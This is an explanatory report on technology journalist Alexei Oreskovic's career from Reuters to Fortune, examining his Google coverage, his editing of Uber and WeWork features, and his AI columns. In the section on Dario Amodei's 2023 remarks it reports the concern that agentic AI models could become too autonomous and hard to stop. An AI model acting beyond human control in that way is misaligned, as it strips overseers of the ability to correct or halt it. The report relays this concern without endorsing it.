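# Alexei Oreskovic: a technology journalist's career from Reuters to Fortune

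## Covering Google and internet companies for Reuters, to 2015

Alexei Oreskovic is a technology journalist in San Francisco and the tech editor and West Coast bureau chief of Fortune. He has covered the technology industry for more than two decades, according to his Fortune staff biography, *Alexei Oreskovic*. He reported on Google and other internet companies for Reuters from about 2008 to early 2015, then worked as an editor at Business Insider until 2022. He joined Fortune as deputy tech editor in May 2022 and later became tech editor. Fortune also made him a bureau chief in June 2026, as Roush reported in *Fortune promotes three staffers* (2026). He now mainly covers artificial intelligence (AI), which was an occasional subject for him at Reuters.

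### Reports, columns and edited articles

Where Oreskovic worked is easier to establish than what he thinks. He has left news agency reports, signed columns, and articles he edited for other people, and these differ a good deal in how much they can show about his views.

A news agency report is a short factual story that an agency such as Reuters sells to many outlets, and its writer keeps his own opinion out of it. It is good evidence of what he knew on a given day, whom he called and which facts he put first, though his editor is partly responsible for the choice of facts. It gives little evidence of what he believed. The headline is even weaker evidence, because outlets often write their own. One of Oreskovic's stories from October 2014 ran as *Google steps up its artificial intelligence research* on the Australian site iTnews and as *Google Bolsters Artificial Intelligence Efforts With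 Oxford University Partnership* on Entrepreneur magazine's site.

In a signed column, often the opening essay of a newsletter, a journalist comments in his own voice. On 18 November 2026, Oreskovic published a news story and a newsletter column about the AI developer Anthropic. The news story gave the price of Anthropic's shares in its stock market listing, $83 each. The column's headline described a message from the chipmaker Nvidia to Wall Street as one that "couldn't come at a better time" for Anthropic. At Reuters, he would have needed to quote an analyst making that remark. His columns are therefore the best place to look for his opinions, and he wrote those relevant to this report at Fortune, long after 2015.

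An editor's work is harder to trace than a reporter's. A memo to Business Insider's staff, published by the business journalism site Talking Biz News, credits Oreskovic as lead editor of Julie Bort's account of how Travis Kalanick lost his job as head of Uber. Such work is evidence of the subjects an editor thinks deserve months of effort and the standard he holds reporters to, but the claims and conclusions are the reporter's.

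### From The Street to Reuters

The sources contain little about how Oreskovic started. Alyson Shontell, his editor in chief first at Business Insider and then at Fortune, told Fortune's staff in a 2022 memo that he had been a tech correspondent for Reuters and for The Street, a financial news website. Talking Biz News published the memo in *Fortune hires Ojalvo as ME, Oreskovic as deputy tech editor, makes promotions*. According to his Fortune biography, he also covered the dotcom boom and bust around 2000, when investors bid up the shares of internet companies and then dumped them. He may have been at The Street during the crash, but that is a guess, because Shontell gave no dates for that job and the biography does not mention it.

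In an earlier memo, which Talking Biz News also published, Shontell wrote that Oreskovic had spent seven years as a technology correspondent at Reuters before joining Business Insider. He moved in about 2015, so he started at Reuters in about 2008. He led the agency's coverage of Google, Facebook and Twitter.

### The Google beat

Oreskovic's iTnews author page gives a fair idea of his beat, the companies or subject he followed continuously. iTnews, a site for people who work in information technology, carried twenty stories with his byline between June 2012 and October 2014. Google appears in fourteen of the headlines on iTnews' *Alexei Oreskovic*. The other six stories concern Yahoo (twice), Facebook, Apple, Snapchat and a plan by the Winklevoss twins to sell shares in a Bitcoin trust. Eight of the twenty are mainly about privacy, a regulator or a court, and most of the others announce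 products, such as a tablet, a debit card and a new version of Yahoo's email. The editors chose stories to suit their readers and left out at least one that now looks more important than any they ran, about Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind.

In July 2012 Yahoo, by then a struggling web company, hired Marissa Mayer from Google as its chief executive. The agency story in iTnews, *Yahoo snares Google's Mayer as CEO in surprise hire*, is a handful of short paragraphs reporting the appointment, a two percent rise in Yahoo's shares and that Mayer had beaten the acting chief executive, Ross Levinsohn. The expanded version, *Yahoo turns to Google's Mayer for revival* (Oreskovic and Lauria, 2012), included comments from Mayer, who told Reuters that the argument over whether Yahoo was a media company or a technology company was "very uninteresting", since most large technology companies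 did a lot of business in media. Oreskovic and his colleague Peter Lauria also cited several unnamed sources. One called Levinsohn's strategy "uninspired", and a Google insider described Mayer as intellectually impressive, and as stubborn when she had the data on her side.

In two passages of that story, the reporters came about as close to judgement as agency reporters do. They wrote that the choice of Mayer pointed to a renewed emphasis on web technology over online content, and that her standing at Google seemed to have slipped because she was not among the executives who reported directly to Larry Page after he became chief executive. They also reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, rejected the idea that she left because Google had marginalised her.

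In June 2013 Google paid just over $1 billion in cash for Waze, an Israeli company whose 47 million users supplied it with live traffic data through their phones. Later that month Oreskovic reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, had opened a preliminary inquiry. Google and the FTC both declined to comment. In iTnews' *Regulators looking into Google's Waze acquisition*, Oreskovic explained that Google had closed the purchase without US approval because Waze's American revenue and assets fell below $70.9 million, the threshold for a review. He wrote that it was unclear what the FTC wanted to know. It might have been checking how Google had valued those American assets, and so whether Google had been right to skip the review, or it might have been asking whether the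 deal harmed competition. He also specified that the inquiry had not reached the stage of an investigation and that Google was cooperating voluntarily.

In August 2013, Oreskovic reported on Facebook's plans for facial recognition, a subject close to AI, though he did not use that term. Facebook's existing Tag Suggest feature proposed names for the faces in a newly uploaded photo by comparing them with earlier photos in which users had been tagged. The company now proposed to add the public profile photos of most of its more than one billion members to the comparison set. In the story, which iTnews ran as *Facebook mulls huge facial recognition database*, Oreskovic treated the plan entirely as a matter of privacy. He reported that Facebook did not offer the feature in Europe because of regulators' concerns, that members could opt out, and that Google asked for consent before using similar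 technology on its own social network. Erin Egan, Facebook's chief privacy officer, told him that the company could "absolutely not" promise to avoid other uses of the technology, but that it would be open about any change.

In May 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could require search engines to remove links to information about them that was inadequate or out of date. The next day a source who was not authorised to speak publicly told Oreskovic that requests were already arriving and that Google had not worked out how to handle them. The source said Google would need an "army of removal experts" in each of the 28 EU countries, and did not yet know whether those people would simply delete links or judge each request on its merits.

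Oreskovic set that alarm against a sum from Colin Gillis, an analyst at BGC Partners. At $15 an hour, a million hours of work would cost Google $15 million, against yearly revenue of roughly $60 billion. He also quoted Jeffrey Rosen, a law professor who expected search engines to remove too much for fear of liability, and he told readers that Rosen was a long-standing critic of such laws and that Google had asked him to speak to reporters. With that disclosure, readers of iTnews' *Google 'not ready' for EU take-down requests* could discount Rosen's opinion as they saw fit. (Nobody in the story uses the words "not ready", which is a small example of why headlines make poor evidence.)

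Oreskovic's report on the Snapchat settlement, also in May 2014, can be compared with the government's own account. Snapchat had told users that photos sent through its service disappeared. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive, that Snapchat had collected more personal data than it admitted, and that its failure to secure a feature called Find Friends had let attackers compile a database of 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers. Oreskovic described the same charges in plainer words, without naming the feature. In iTnews' *Snapchat agrees to monitoring over false deleting claims*, he began with the settlement and then gave its main consequence for the company, twenty years of privacy monitoring by an independent professional. He included Snapchat's admission that some things "didn't get the attention they could have" while it was busy building its product. He attributed the charges to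 the FTC and offered no verdict on Snapchat.

### DeepMind and the Oxford researchers

For Oreskovic, Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 was another deal on his beat. DeepMind, now the core of Google's AI research, was then a small London company little known outside its field. The technology news website Re/code reported the purchase first. Gannes (2014) published the news and the price in *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* at 4:25 p.m. California time on a Sunday. Gannes wrote that Google had confirmed the purchase after Re/code asked about it but would not disclose the price.

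Reuters followed with *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014), which Oreskovic reported from San Francisco and Greg Roumeliotis from New York. The report ran to six paragraphs and fewer than 150 words. It opened with Google's statement that it had agreed to buy the company. It credited Re/code with the earlier report and the $400 million price, and noted that the site had not disclosed its source for the figure. Google's spokesman would not discuss the price, and the reporters could not immediately reach DeepMind. Citing the company's website, they described its work as general-purpose learning algorithms with applications in simulations, e-commerce and games. The last two paragraphs gave background on Google, which was working on self-driving cars and robots, had hired the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2012, and in 2013 had announced a Quantum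 Artificial Intelligence Lab with NASA and several universities. The Indian site of Business Insider, which Oreskovic joined about a year later, also ran the report and credited Jeremy Laurence as its editor.

The reporters were right to be cautious about the price. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a 2026 review in The Spectator, gives it as $650 million. Accounts of DeepMind's founding also differed. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis wrote that it was founded in 2012, but the Spectator's reviewer wrote that the company was four years old when it was sold, which would mean 2010. They listed the founders as Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Liz Gannes of Re/code also named Hassabis and Legg, but listed Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, as the third founder.

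The Information, another technology news site, also reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis did not mention the board. Their omission is weak evidence that they had no interest in the control of AI, though the later argument over that question may make the board look like the most important fact of the episode. Their agency story was only 150 words long and written on a Sunday. They may have filed before The Information published, been unable to confirm its report, or judged the board a minor term of the contract. Nothing in the story indicates which explanation is more likely.

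He returned to the subject on 23 October 2014, this time as the only reporter, in *Google bolsters artificial intelligence efforts, partners with Oxford* (Oreskovic, 2014). Google had announced in a blog post that it was hiring more than half a dozen AI researchers for the DeepMind team and starting a research partnership with Oxford University. Three of the hires were specialists in computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises what is in an image. One of them, the Oxford professor Andrew Zisserman, had won the Marr Prize, an award in that field, three times. Another four were the founders of Dark Blue Labs, who would work on helping machines understand what users say to them. Three of the professors would keep part-time posts at Oxford. Google promised the university a "substantial contribution", and Oreskovic noted that it gave no further financial details.

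For readers new to the field, he explained AI as work on the intelligence of machines and software, often with the aim of emulating human intelligence. The motives he gave for Google were all commercial. It wanted to keep its dominance in internet search and to develop new products such as robots and self-driving cars. As in January, he wrote nothing about an ethics board or any risk from the technology. The omission matters slightly more here because nine months had passed and he did mention the DeepMind purchase, in a sentence of background that gave the price, still attributed to "media reports". But he was covering a hiring announcement, and a report of that announcement was what the news agency's customers had paid for. The story does show that AI entered his work as a part of Google's business that the company was spending money and recruiting professors to expand.

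## Editing technology news at Business Insider, 2015 to 2022

Oreskovic moved to Business Insider, a New York-based online business publication, around early 2015, a few months after his story on the Oxford researchers. He spent seven years there, mostly as an editor, so most of his work appeared under other people's names. The best evidence of what he did is a set of staff memos by Alyson Shontell, the editor in chief, who promoted him twice. The memos are useful for his titles and duties, but their praise is weaker evidence because an employer announcing a promotion has reason to be generous.

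### Running the San Francisco bureau

In the first memo, which Talking Biz News published, Shontell named him tech editor and West Coast bureau chief, in charge of the publication's staff in that region. She wished her staff a happy new year without saying which year, but the contents point to January 2017. She wrote that he had joined two years earlier, which rules out January 2016, because in January 2014 he was at Reuters, reporting on Google's purchase of DeepMind. January 2018 looks too late. Shontell called Julie Bort, a reporter she promoted in the same memo, a five-year veteran of Business Insider, and Adweek, an advertising and media trade magazine, reported that Bort started there in 2011. Shontell also said she planned to hire another senior person in San Francisco, and she had done so by May 2017.

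Shontell said he was deputy tech editor before this promotion, while Adweek said he was senior editor for the technology section. Both may be right if his title changed during those two years. If only one is right, Shontell's is the safer choice, because she was his boss and Adweek's short notice misspells the first names of both people it is about.

Shontell said that as deputy, Oreskovic had helped build the San Francisco team and had overseen scoops that moved share prices, interviews with well-known people and long investigations. In his new job, he was in charge of that team and responsible for expanding it. Steven Tweedie and Dave Smith continued to run the east coast tech team with him. Shontell also wanted him to be more involved in other work done from the west coast, including the innovation section and the evening news team, and to act as a mentor there.

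Business Insider hired Troy Wolverton as senior technology editor in San Francisco, Roush (2017) reported in *Business Insider hires advertising editor, senior tech editor*. He was to work closely with Oreskovic on expanding the bureau. Wolverton had spent eleven years at The San Jose Mercury News, Silicon Valley's local daily, and before that had worked at The Street, as Oreskovic had. In the same announcement, Shontell said Business Insider had 80 million American readers a month and 17 international editions.

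Oreskovic's biography at Fortune also lists the title global tech editor, without a date. He probably received it between January 2017, when Shontell named him tech editor, and September 2020, when he moved to a new post and she said she would fill his old one with "a global tech editor". She still referred to him as West Coast bureau chief that September, so he seems to have held both titles at once.

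### The fall of two founders

Shontell credited Oreskovic with work on two long features, each about a founder who built a very large company and then lost control of it.

The first is Bort's account of Travis Kalanick's 2017 removal as chief executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company he co-founded. This is almost certainly *The Takedown of Travis Kalanick*, which Business Insider promoted to subscribers as a story of infighting, backstabbing and multimillion-dollar exit packages. In the opening scene, which Business Insider also published as a free extract, Kalanick is about to take a Sunday nap when a friend sends him a link to a blog post by Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, alleging sexual harassment and retaliation at the company. Emil Michael, Kalanick's confidant and Uber's senior vice president of business, then bursts into the room waving his phone. Kalanick has never heard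 of Fowler but realizes he has a problem.

A companion article was about Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, a venture capital firm and one of Uber's first backers. By late April 2017 Gurley was sleeping badly, had put on weight and had taken up yoga. Then Katrina Lake, the head of Stitch Fix, a clothing company in which Benchmark had also invested, sent him an angry email accusing him of doing too little to fix Uber and of shirking his responsibility to make Silicon Valley a better place. According to Business Insider's *How a harshly-worded email from Stitch Fix CEO Katrina Lake convinced Uber*, Gurley saw that Benchmark would suffer either way, because founders would be wary of taking its money if he led a revolt against one of them, and the firm would look complicit if he did nothing. He decided that Kalanick had to go and that he would find another way if the board would not act, and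 within a few months he had sued Kalanick.

Kalanick's departure and the lawsuit were public events. The feature added Gurley's motives, including who had pressed him, what he feared and when he made up his mind. It also handled sources differently from Oreskovic's reporting at Reuters. When he and Peter Lauria used unnamed sources on Marissa Mayer's move to Yahoo, they attributed each remark to a source and roughly described who that was. The companion article describes Gurley's sleep, weight and reasoning without attributing the details to anyone. Readers cannot tell whether they came from Gurley, one of his poker friends or somebody who disliked him. This is a common convention in narrative features, and it requires readers to trust the reporter and her editor much more than an agency story does.

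The second feature was about WeWork, which leased office buildings, divided them up and rented out the space. Under its co-founder Adam Neumann, the company had grown from about 2,200 employees in early 2017 to more than 10,000 in 2019, and he talked of a $100 billion stock market listing. Investors balked, the expected valuation fell by 75%, and Neumann lost his job as chief executive in September 2019. Bort and Morris published their account, *Sex, tequila, and a tiger*, within days of the appointment of his two successors. Shontell recalled that Oreskovic "stayed up all hours on a weekend" to get it out.

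Bort and her colleague Meghan Morris spoke to 20 people who had worked at WeWork or done business with it. They named none of them, explaining that their sources had signed nondisclosure agreements. The insiders said staff at WeWork's buildings learned to have cases of a $140-a-bottle tequila ready when Neumann visited, and to play music so loudly that customers complained. According to them, Neumann held meetings in chauffeured cars, with an empty second car following to take the other person back, and employees had to attend an annual camp where they slept in tents. Attendees described open drug use and sex within earshot.

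Former employees said that Neumann gave jobs to friends and relatives with little experience, and a former recruiter said that the company could do nothing when these hires failed to turn up for work. More than a dozen women told the reporters that women on their teams were treated inappropriately. Several said that colleagues had left them out of meetings, and one said that her unit's head had presented her work to the board as his own. Two former executives were already suing WeWork, alleging discrimination and harassment, and the company had called both suits meritless. A WeWork representative told Business Insider that the company had "zero tolerance" for the behaviour in the article, and a spokeswoman for Neumann and his wife described WeWork as a nurturing place to work that had suffered some growing pains.

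The tiger, which makes up a third of the headline, comes from a second-hand anecdote and has weaker support than most of this. A former assistant said that a colleague had helped Neumann at a meeting with wealthy Saudis in a Los Angeles mansion where a live tiger walked about. A former executive had heard the same story. Neither claimed to have seen the animal, and the reporters made that clear in the text, so nobody who read to the end could feel misled.

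The article is also less hostile to Neumann than its title suggests. Employees praised his gift for motivating people, and the reporters themselves doubted at the end whether staff would work such hours without him. They thought it far from certain that WeWork could become a normal company, and noted that Uber had replaced its founder and still could not make a profit.

It is hard to say how much Oreskovic shaped either piece. Bort and Morris credited a junior colleague, Alex Nicoll, with additional reporting but, as is usual, did not mention an editor. The evidence for his part in the WeWork story is therefore Shontell's memo, and working through a weekend could mean anything from rebuilding the article to checking it line by line. She called him the "lead editor" of the Uber feature, which implies a larger role. She also described him as a wordsmith who could turn gibberish into something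 gripping, and said she begged him to edit whatever she wrote.

### The features desk

On 11 September 2020 Shontell announced that Oreskovic would become Business Insider's first tech features editor, commissioning and shaping long articles and investigations. She explained her reasons in a memo, which Roush (2020) published in *Business Insider is creating a tech features team*. When she was a young tech reporter there, the team was small, and reporters all made slideshows to attract page views, rushed to breaking news, kept up with the companies they covered, and fitted in a few investigations. She wrote that the publication could now let some people do just one job.

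She wrote that the new desk's "single mission" was to have an impact in Silicon Valley. Editors generally use "impact" to mean a story's consequences, such as a resignation, a lawsuit or a change of policy. The team would have long-term goals but also take on shorter assignments. She wanted stories that would solve some of Silicon Valley's mysteries, win prizes and move the industry forward. The last aim is odd for an investigative team, because the stories she held up as models had not helped anyone at Uber or WeWork move forward, except perhaps as a warning.

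Oreskovic recruited three reporters from inside the newsroom. Morris had covered WeWork and the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Rob Price had reported on Facebook, including Mark Zuckerberg's private office and security team. Becky Peterson covered Palantir, a secretive company that sells data-analysis software. Oreskovic was to add a few more reporters and a deputy. His previous team reported to Shontell until she found a new global tech editor.

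He had given up a large management job for a smaller team and fewer, longer stories. He was still the tech section's features editor when he left for Fortune in May 2022, according to his biography there, so he ran the desk for at most twenty months. The biography doesn't mention any specific stories the desk produced.

### The awards

Fortune's biography also says that the team he led at Business Insider won several awards for its technology coverage, but doesn't name them. Shontell said in 2020 that Oreskovic's own tech journalism had won awards, also without naming them.

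Three journalism prize lists from this period show no award for Business Insider's technology coverage. The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW) runs one of the main American contests for business journalism. Its *2018 Best in Business Contest Winners and Honorees* includes no entry from Business Insider. SABEW's *2020 Best in Business Awards Honorees* includes one honourable mention for the publication, in the health and science category, for Nicole Einbinder's article on a company that sells essential oils. The San Francisco Press Club's *2019 Dinner Award Winners* also omits Business Insider, though it lists Bloomberg's local reporters repeatedly.

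These absences do not refute the claim. The WeWork feature came out in September 2019, too late for SABEW's 2018 contest and too early for its 2020 one, and the features desk had less than four months to publish anything eligible for 2020. There are also many other journalism prizes. For now, the claim rests on statements by Fortune and Shontell, two of his employers.

### His own writing, and AI

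Oreskovic still did some writing after he became an editor. His author page at Entrepreneur, which republishes articles from other outlets, labels him a Reuters journalist and lists two pieces without a date or an original publisher. One reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Twitter's board was leaning towards an insider as its next chief executive. That fits the summer of 2015, since Dick Costolo announced in June that he would step down as chief executive and Twitter gave the job permanently to co-founder Jack Dorsey in October. Oreskovic was at Business Insider by then, so the Reuters label is probably out of date, at least for that article.

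The other piece is about I/O, Google's annual conference for software developers. The headline describes Google as "playing defense instead of setting the agenda", and according to the line beneath it, the year's products have a feeling of déjà vu. The criticism is a commercial one, that Google was following its competitors. An editor may have written both lines, but if they reflect the article accurately, Oreskovic was judging Google in a way his Reuters reports had not allowed, and the piece is more likely to have been written for Business Insider than for a news agency.

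Shontell did not mention artificial intelligence in any of the three memos, including the one in which she set out what an ambitious technology desk should investigate in 2020. Of the companies she did mention, Palantir comes closest to the subject, but she presented it as a mystery to solve and did not refer to its technology. The others were a ride-hailing service, an office landlord, a social network and Zenefits, a start-up whose troubles Bort had investigated. Shontell was listing the work she was proudest of, so the memos don't show how often Oreskovic's reporters wrote about AI from day to day. But the stories that made his name as an editor were about founders, their financial backers and the people who eventually forced the founders out, and AI was at most a minor part of the work for which Business Insider promoted him.

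## Joining Fortune as AI became a mass product, 2022 to 2024

In the spring of 2022 Shontell hired Oreskovic again, this time at Fortune, where she was by then editor in chief. According to her hiring memo in Talking Biz News, from mid-May he would expand the team of beat reporters and help a colleague, Mike Kiley, choose a workspace in San Francisco, where Fortune was reopening its office. Shontell did not mention AI in this memo either. About six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a mass product.

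### A tech editor alongside an AI editor

Oreskovic introduced himself to his newsletter readers as deputy tech editor on 11 October 2022 and as tech editor on 7 December, so he was promoted at some point in those eight weeks.

Fortune has a separate AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, who works from London, rejoined the magazine in 2019 and is the lead author of its AI newsletter, Eye on AI, according to his staff profile. Oreskovic is responsible for technology more widely. Fortune's list of his articles from his first year includes pieces on Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, the ownership of TikTok's parent company and Apple's headset. In August 2022 he also wrote a column on Adam Neumann, whose fall at WeWork he had helped cover, under a headline that called Neumann "the ultimate case study in 'failing up'".

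Oreskovic wrote the first three AI columns discussed here for Eye on AI while Kahn was away, so he had to write about AI. The columns are good evidence of his views on the subject, but little evidence that he would have chosen it himself. His later columns appeared in *Data Sheet*, Fortune's daily newsletter on the technology business, now called Fortune Tech, where he could have written about any company he liked.

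### Standing in for Jeremy Kahn

In October 2022 six robot makers published an open letter pledging not to weaponise their machines and asking the rest of the industry to do the same. Oreskovic wrote in *Is it too early to worry about killer robots?* (2022) that the letter did not reassure him, because he wondered why the companies suddenly felt the need to write it. One likely reason was a four-legged machine with an automatic rifle strapped to its back that had appeared on Twitter. It looked like a robot from Boston Dynamics, one of the signatories, but someone in Russia had apparently built it.

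He then pointed out that Boston Dynamics and iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had both started with money from the US military and had designed products for the battlefield. Both had since turned to civilian customers, but he thought companies with such a history could hardly be surprised when somebody armed their products. He expected AI and robotics to bring huge benefits in fields from health care to agriculture. He also thought the dangers were real, whether from people misusing the technology or from products designed to do harm, and that it "shouldn't be deemed alarmist" to warn about them.

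That conclusion is modest, and the column supports it for robots but less well for AI. A walking machine with a rifle is dangerous with or without AI, and Oreskovic moved from armed robots to AI and self-driving cars without an intermediate step. The letter is also ambiguous evidence, since companies that sell robots to civilians have a commercial reason to disown armed ones, however rare those are.

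The same edition carried an item on AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that the company said had beaten a 1969 record for multiplying matrices, a calculation used in thousands of everyday computer tasks. Oreskovic's 2014 coverage of DeepMind had focused on its price and its new staff.

Oreskovic's next turn writing Eye on AI came a few days after ChatGPT's release. Fortune had just held Brainstorm AI, one of its technology conferences, in San Francisco, and he wrote that every guest seemed to have a story about trying the chatbot. *A.I. luminaries expressed awe, and caution, at the technology's breakthrough moment* (Oreskovic, 2022) mostly reports what the speakers said. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would let people without a computer science degree build products with AI. Emad Mostaque, the head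 of Stability AI, said his company's image generator would produce 30 images a second by the following week. The first version, released that August, had taken 5.6 seconds per image.

Some speakers on the same stage also voiced caution. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, said that people should not be "completely delusional about the negative impact". Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, worried that people would use open-source models, which anyone can use and adapt, to build spam bots as well as educational tutors. James Manyika of Google said that many in the industry would welcome regulation.

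Oreskovic himself called the tools "mind-boggling" and said the people urging caution understood the technology's power "better than anyone". The second judgement is debatable because most of the speakers he quoted ran, financed or worked for companies selling AI. They had the knowledge to assess its power but also a motive to exaggerate it.

Oreskovic was more reliable when he described what he saw. Mostaque had given his image generator four photographs of Kahn, and it produced a realistic picture of Kahn in a spacesuit with the Earth behind him. Mostaque then asked for the same picture as a Van Gogh. Oreskovic reported that the brushstrokes were convincing but the face was no longer Kahn's.

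His third column for Kahn, *The A.I. lawyer's courtroom debut is a stunt* (Oreskovic, 2023), began with a plan by DoNotPay founder Joshua Browder to send a defendant into traffic court with a hidden earpiece. An AI system would follow the proceedings and tell the defendant what to say. Oreskovic dismissed this as a self-serving stunt and asked instead whether AI might one day replace the judges and juries who decide cases.

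He argued that AI already makes many smaller decisions of that kind. It chooses what people see on social media, whether a phone recognises its owner's face and, at some insurers, whether a claim initially looks fraudulent. He then imagined a jury of twelve bots, each with its own mixture of values. One might favour gun rights, and another might favour rehabilitation over punishment. The court would reshuffle the values before each case so that lawyers couldn't learn how to play to the jury. He also imagined an AI Supreme Court, free of the justices' personal politics and grievances.

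Oreskovic called all of this "super fanciful". Shuffling the values would stop lawyers from gaming the jury, but he did not address who would choose the values in the pool and their proportions. That person would have much of the power that the scheme is supposed to take from human judges. He had also said earlier in the column that AI has many biases, which is hard to reconcile with a bench that rules by "the dispassionate logic of the machine". His practical conclusion does not depend on either fantasy. He expected AI to take on more decisions about loans and medical treatment, and thought that this less conspicuous change probably deserved as much public discussion as an AI Supreme Court.

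Events soon supported his verdict on DoNotPay. On 25 January, fifteen days after the column, Browder announced that he was postponing the case. He said that State Bar prosecutors had threatened him and that he would probably go to jail for six months if he went ahead. Fortune (2023) reported that the system would have used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to generate its answers.

### Amodei's warning and Altman's removal

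The gravest warning in Oreskovic's articles from these years came from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports the warning, and its headline describes Amodei as a former OpenAI executive who had raised $450 million for a new company. He was speaking in July 2023 at Brainstorm Tech, another Fortune conference, where Kahn asked him about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

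Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present. He thought that in a couple of years models would be good enough at science, engineering and biology to help people do "very bad things" they could not otherwise do. In the long term he worried about models with agency, which act on the internet or through a robot instead of only producing text. Such models might become too autonomous and hard to stop, and existential risk was the extreme case. He told the audience not to "freak out", since it would not happen tomorrow. When Kahn asked whether he was an optimist, Amodei guessed that things would go really well but put the chance that "this will go wrong" at perhaps 10% or 20%.

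The headline thus uses the most distant of Amodei's three worries and leaves out his advice about it. The percentage is also hard to interpret because Amodei did not define "wrong", which could mean anything from a serious accident to the end of humanity. Oreskovic endorsed Amodei's expertise ("Amodei should know") but not his estimate, which he said readers would find comforting or terrifying depending on their temperament. He also took a reporter's detached tone, calling anxiety about AI "a very 2023 problem".

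Three months later, Oreskovic wrote that he felt a milder version of that anxiety himself. *AI moves fast. Let's hope it doesn't break things* (Oreskovic, 2023) drew on several weeks of AI conferences and dinners. His main evidence that AI was moving fast came from an annual summit held by Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm. In October 2022 its speakers had discussed trends in machine learning, and a year later they talked only about generative AI, which produces text and images. Matt Garman, a senior executive at Amazon's cloud business, said that hardly anybody still expected a single model to win. Oreskovic concluded that companies building on AI had to keep checking whether the models they had picked were still the right ones.

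Oreskovic called the pace exciting but "a bit scary" for companies adopting AI, investors backing it and policymakers trying to regulate it. These are worries about making expensive or badly informed decisions. He alluded to a larger worry only near the end. The investor Brad Gerstner had said that AI would be the biggest thing in anyone's lifetime and that 90% of current start-ups and products would be gone in five years. Oreskovic replied, half-jokingly, that "we (hopefully) will be here in five years". He closed by asking whether people were prepared to keep AI from breaking things, but did not answer the question.

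On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Oreskovic followed events over a weekend in a running summary, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023). It relied mainly on other newsrooms, crediting Bloomberg, The Information, The Verge, Forbes, The New York Times and Axios item by item. At Business Insider, he had edited accounts of how two founders lost their companies, but those were written after the outcome was known.

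According to those reports, investors were planning to press for Altman's return with lawsuits. They also planned to withhold computing power with the help of Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The board had agreed in principle to resign and then wavered. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Oreskovic wrote that outsiders did not yet know why the board had acted, and that it was unclear whether the investors' campaign reported by Forbes was connected with the board's talks with Altman reported by The Verge. His one prediction was that the affair would have "huge consequences" for the AI industry.

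By 22 November Altman was returning with a new board. Gordon (2023) reported for Fortune that some 700 employees had threatened to quit and that Ilya Sutskever, a board member reportedly central to the firing, had publicly recanted.

### Elections, open models and the 2024 columns

In December Oreskovic was back at Brainstorm AI, where several speakers were worried about the coming US presidential election. His own claim in *An army of 100 million bots and deepfakes* (Oreskovic, 2023) was that awareness of the danger had grown since Kahn wrote about it in April, but little had been done to deal with it. The article's forecasts came from three speakers. One, Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, expected a disaster "in terms of misinformation" and blamed X and Facebook for gutting the teams that police it. Another, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, put the chance that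 generative AI would influence the election at 95% and said he would be surprised if there were fewer than 100 million bots, each working on a voter one-to-one.

Khosla's number appeared in the headline, with a warning to "buckle up" for AI's "crash landing" in the election, as though the event were certain. In the article, Oreskovic compared Khosla's vision to a science fiction film. The 95% forecast is weaker than it sounds, because almost any use of AI by a campaign could count as influence.

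Hoffman made the most useful argument of the three. The White House and others had promoted watermarks, hidden marks that identify an image as AI-generated. Hoffman replied that watermarks depend on the companies that control the models, and that Russian operatives would run open-source models without watermarks.

Oreskovic took up the problem of open models himself a few weeks later. In *The biggest problem with AI is us* (Oreskovic, 2024), he argued that some of AI's worst faults begin with people. Facial recognition misidentifies people of colour, for instance, because the data it learns from reflect society's prejudices. People also bring their worst traits to their use of AI. He cited a finding by his Fortune colleagues Ben Weiss and Alexandra Sternlicht that many sex chatbots ran on Llama 2, Meta's open-source language model, and that users were creating text simulations of the sexual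 exploitation of minors. Meta could do nothing to stop them, he wrote, because open-source software is meant to let people do as they please with it. That had mattered little for computer operating systems, but he thought it mattered more for AI.

This is his most developed argument about AI from the period, and the example partly undercuts the title. Human cruelty explains why someone would want such a chatbot, but the model was beyond anyone's control because Meta had released it openly. Oreskovic described that consequence clearly but did not ask whether Meta should have decided differently.

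He wrote regularly about AI for the rest of 2024, often about the companies' strategies. *The folly of the AI chatbot wars* (Oreskovic, 2024), from 9 February, is about the competition between chatbots, and a column of 7 May is about whether Apple should buy its way into AI or build its own. *Can we afford to let AI companies ask for forgiveness instead of permission?* (Oreskovic, 2024), from 31 May, is about how much freedom AI companies should have to act first and apologise later. Fortune lists his August article on the quarterly results of Meta, Microsoft and Google under a headline about the companies blowing "blinding amounts of AI smoke".

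### The slowdown forecast of November 2024

*Prepare for reduced LLM speed ahead* (Oreskovic, 2024) is the 12 November 2024 edition of the daily newsletter. His colleague David Meyer wrote its item on language models, which could be mistaken for Oreskovic's boldest forecast about AI and has the more cautious heading "Signs of a possible LLM slowdown". Oreskovic's name is at the top because he signed the opening, about Donald Trump's election victory and a Fortune conference in New York. He mentions AI there only to ask whether executives were "AI washing", or exaggerating their companies' use of it.

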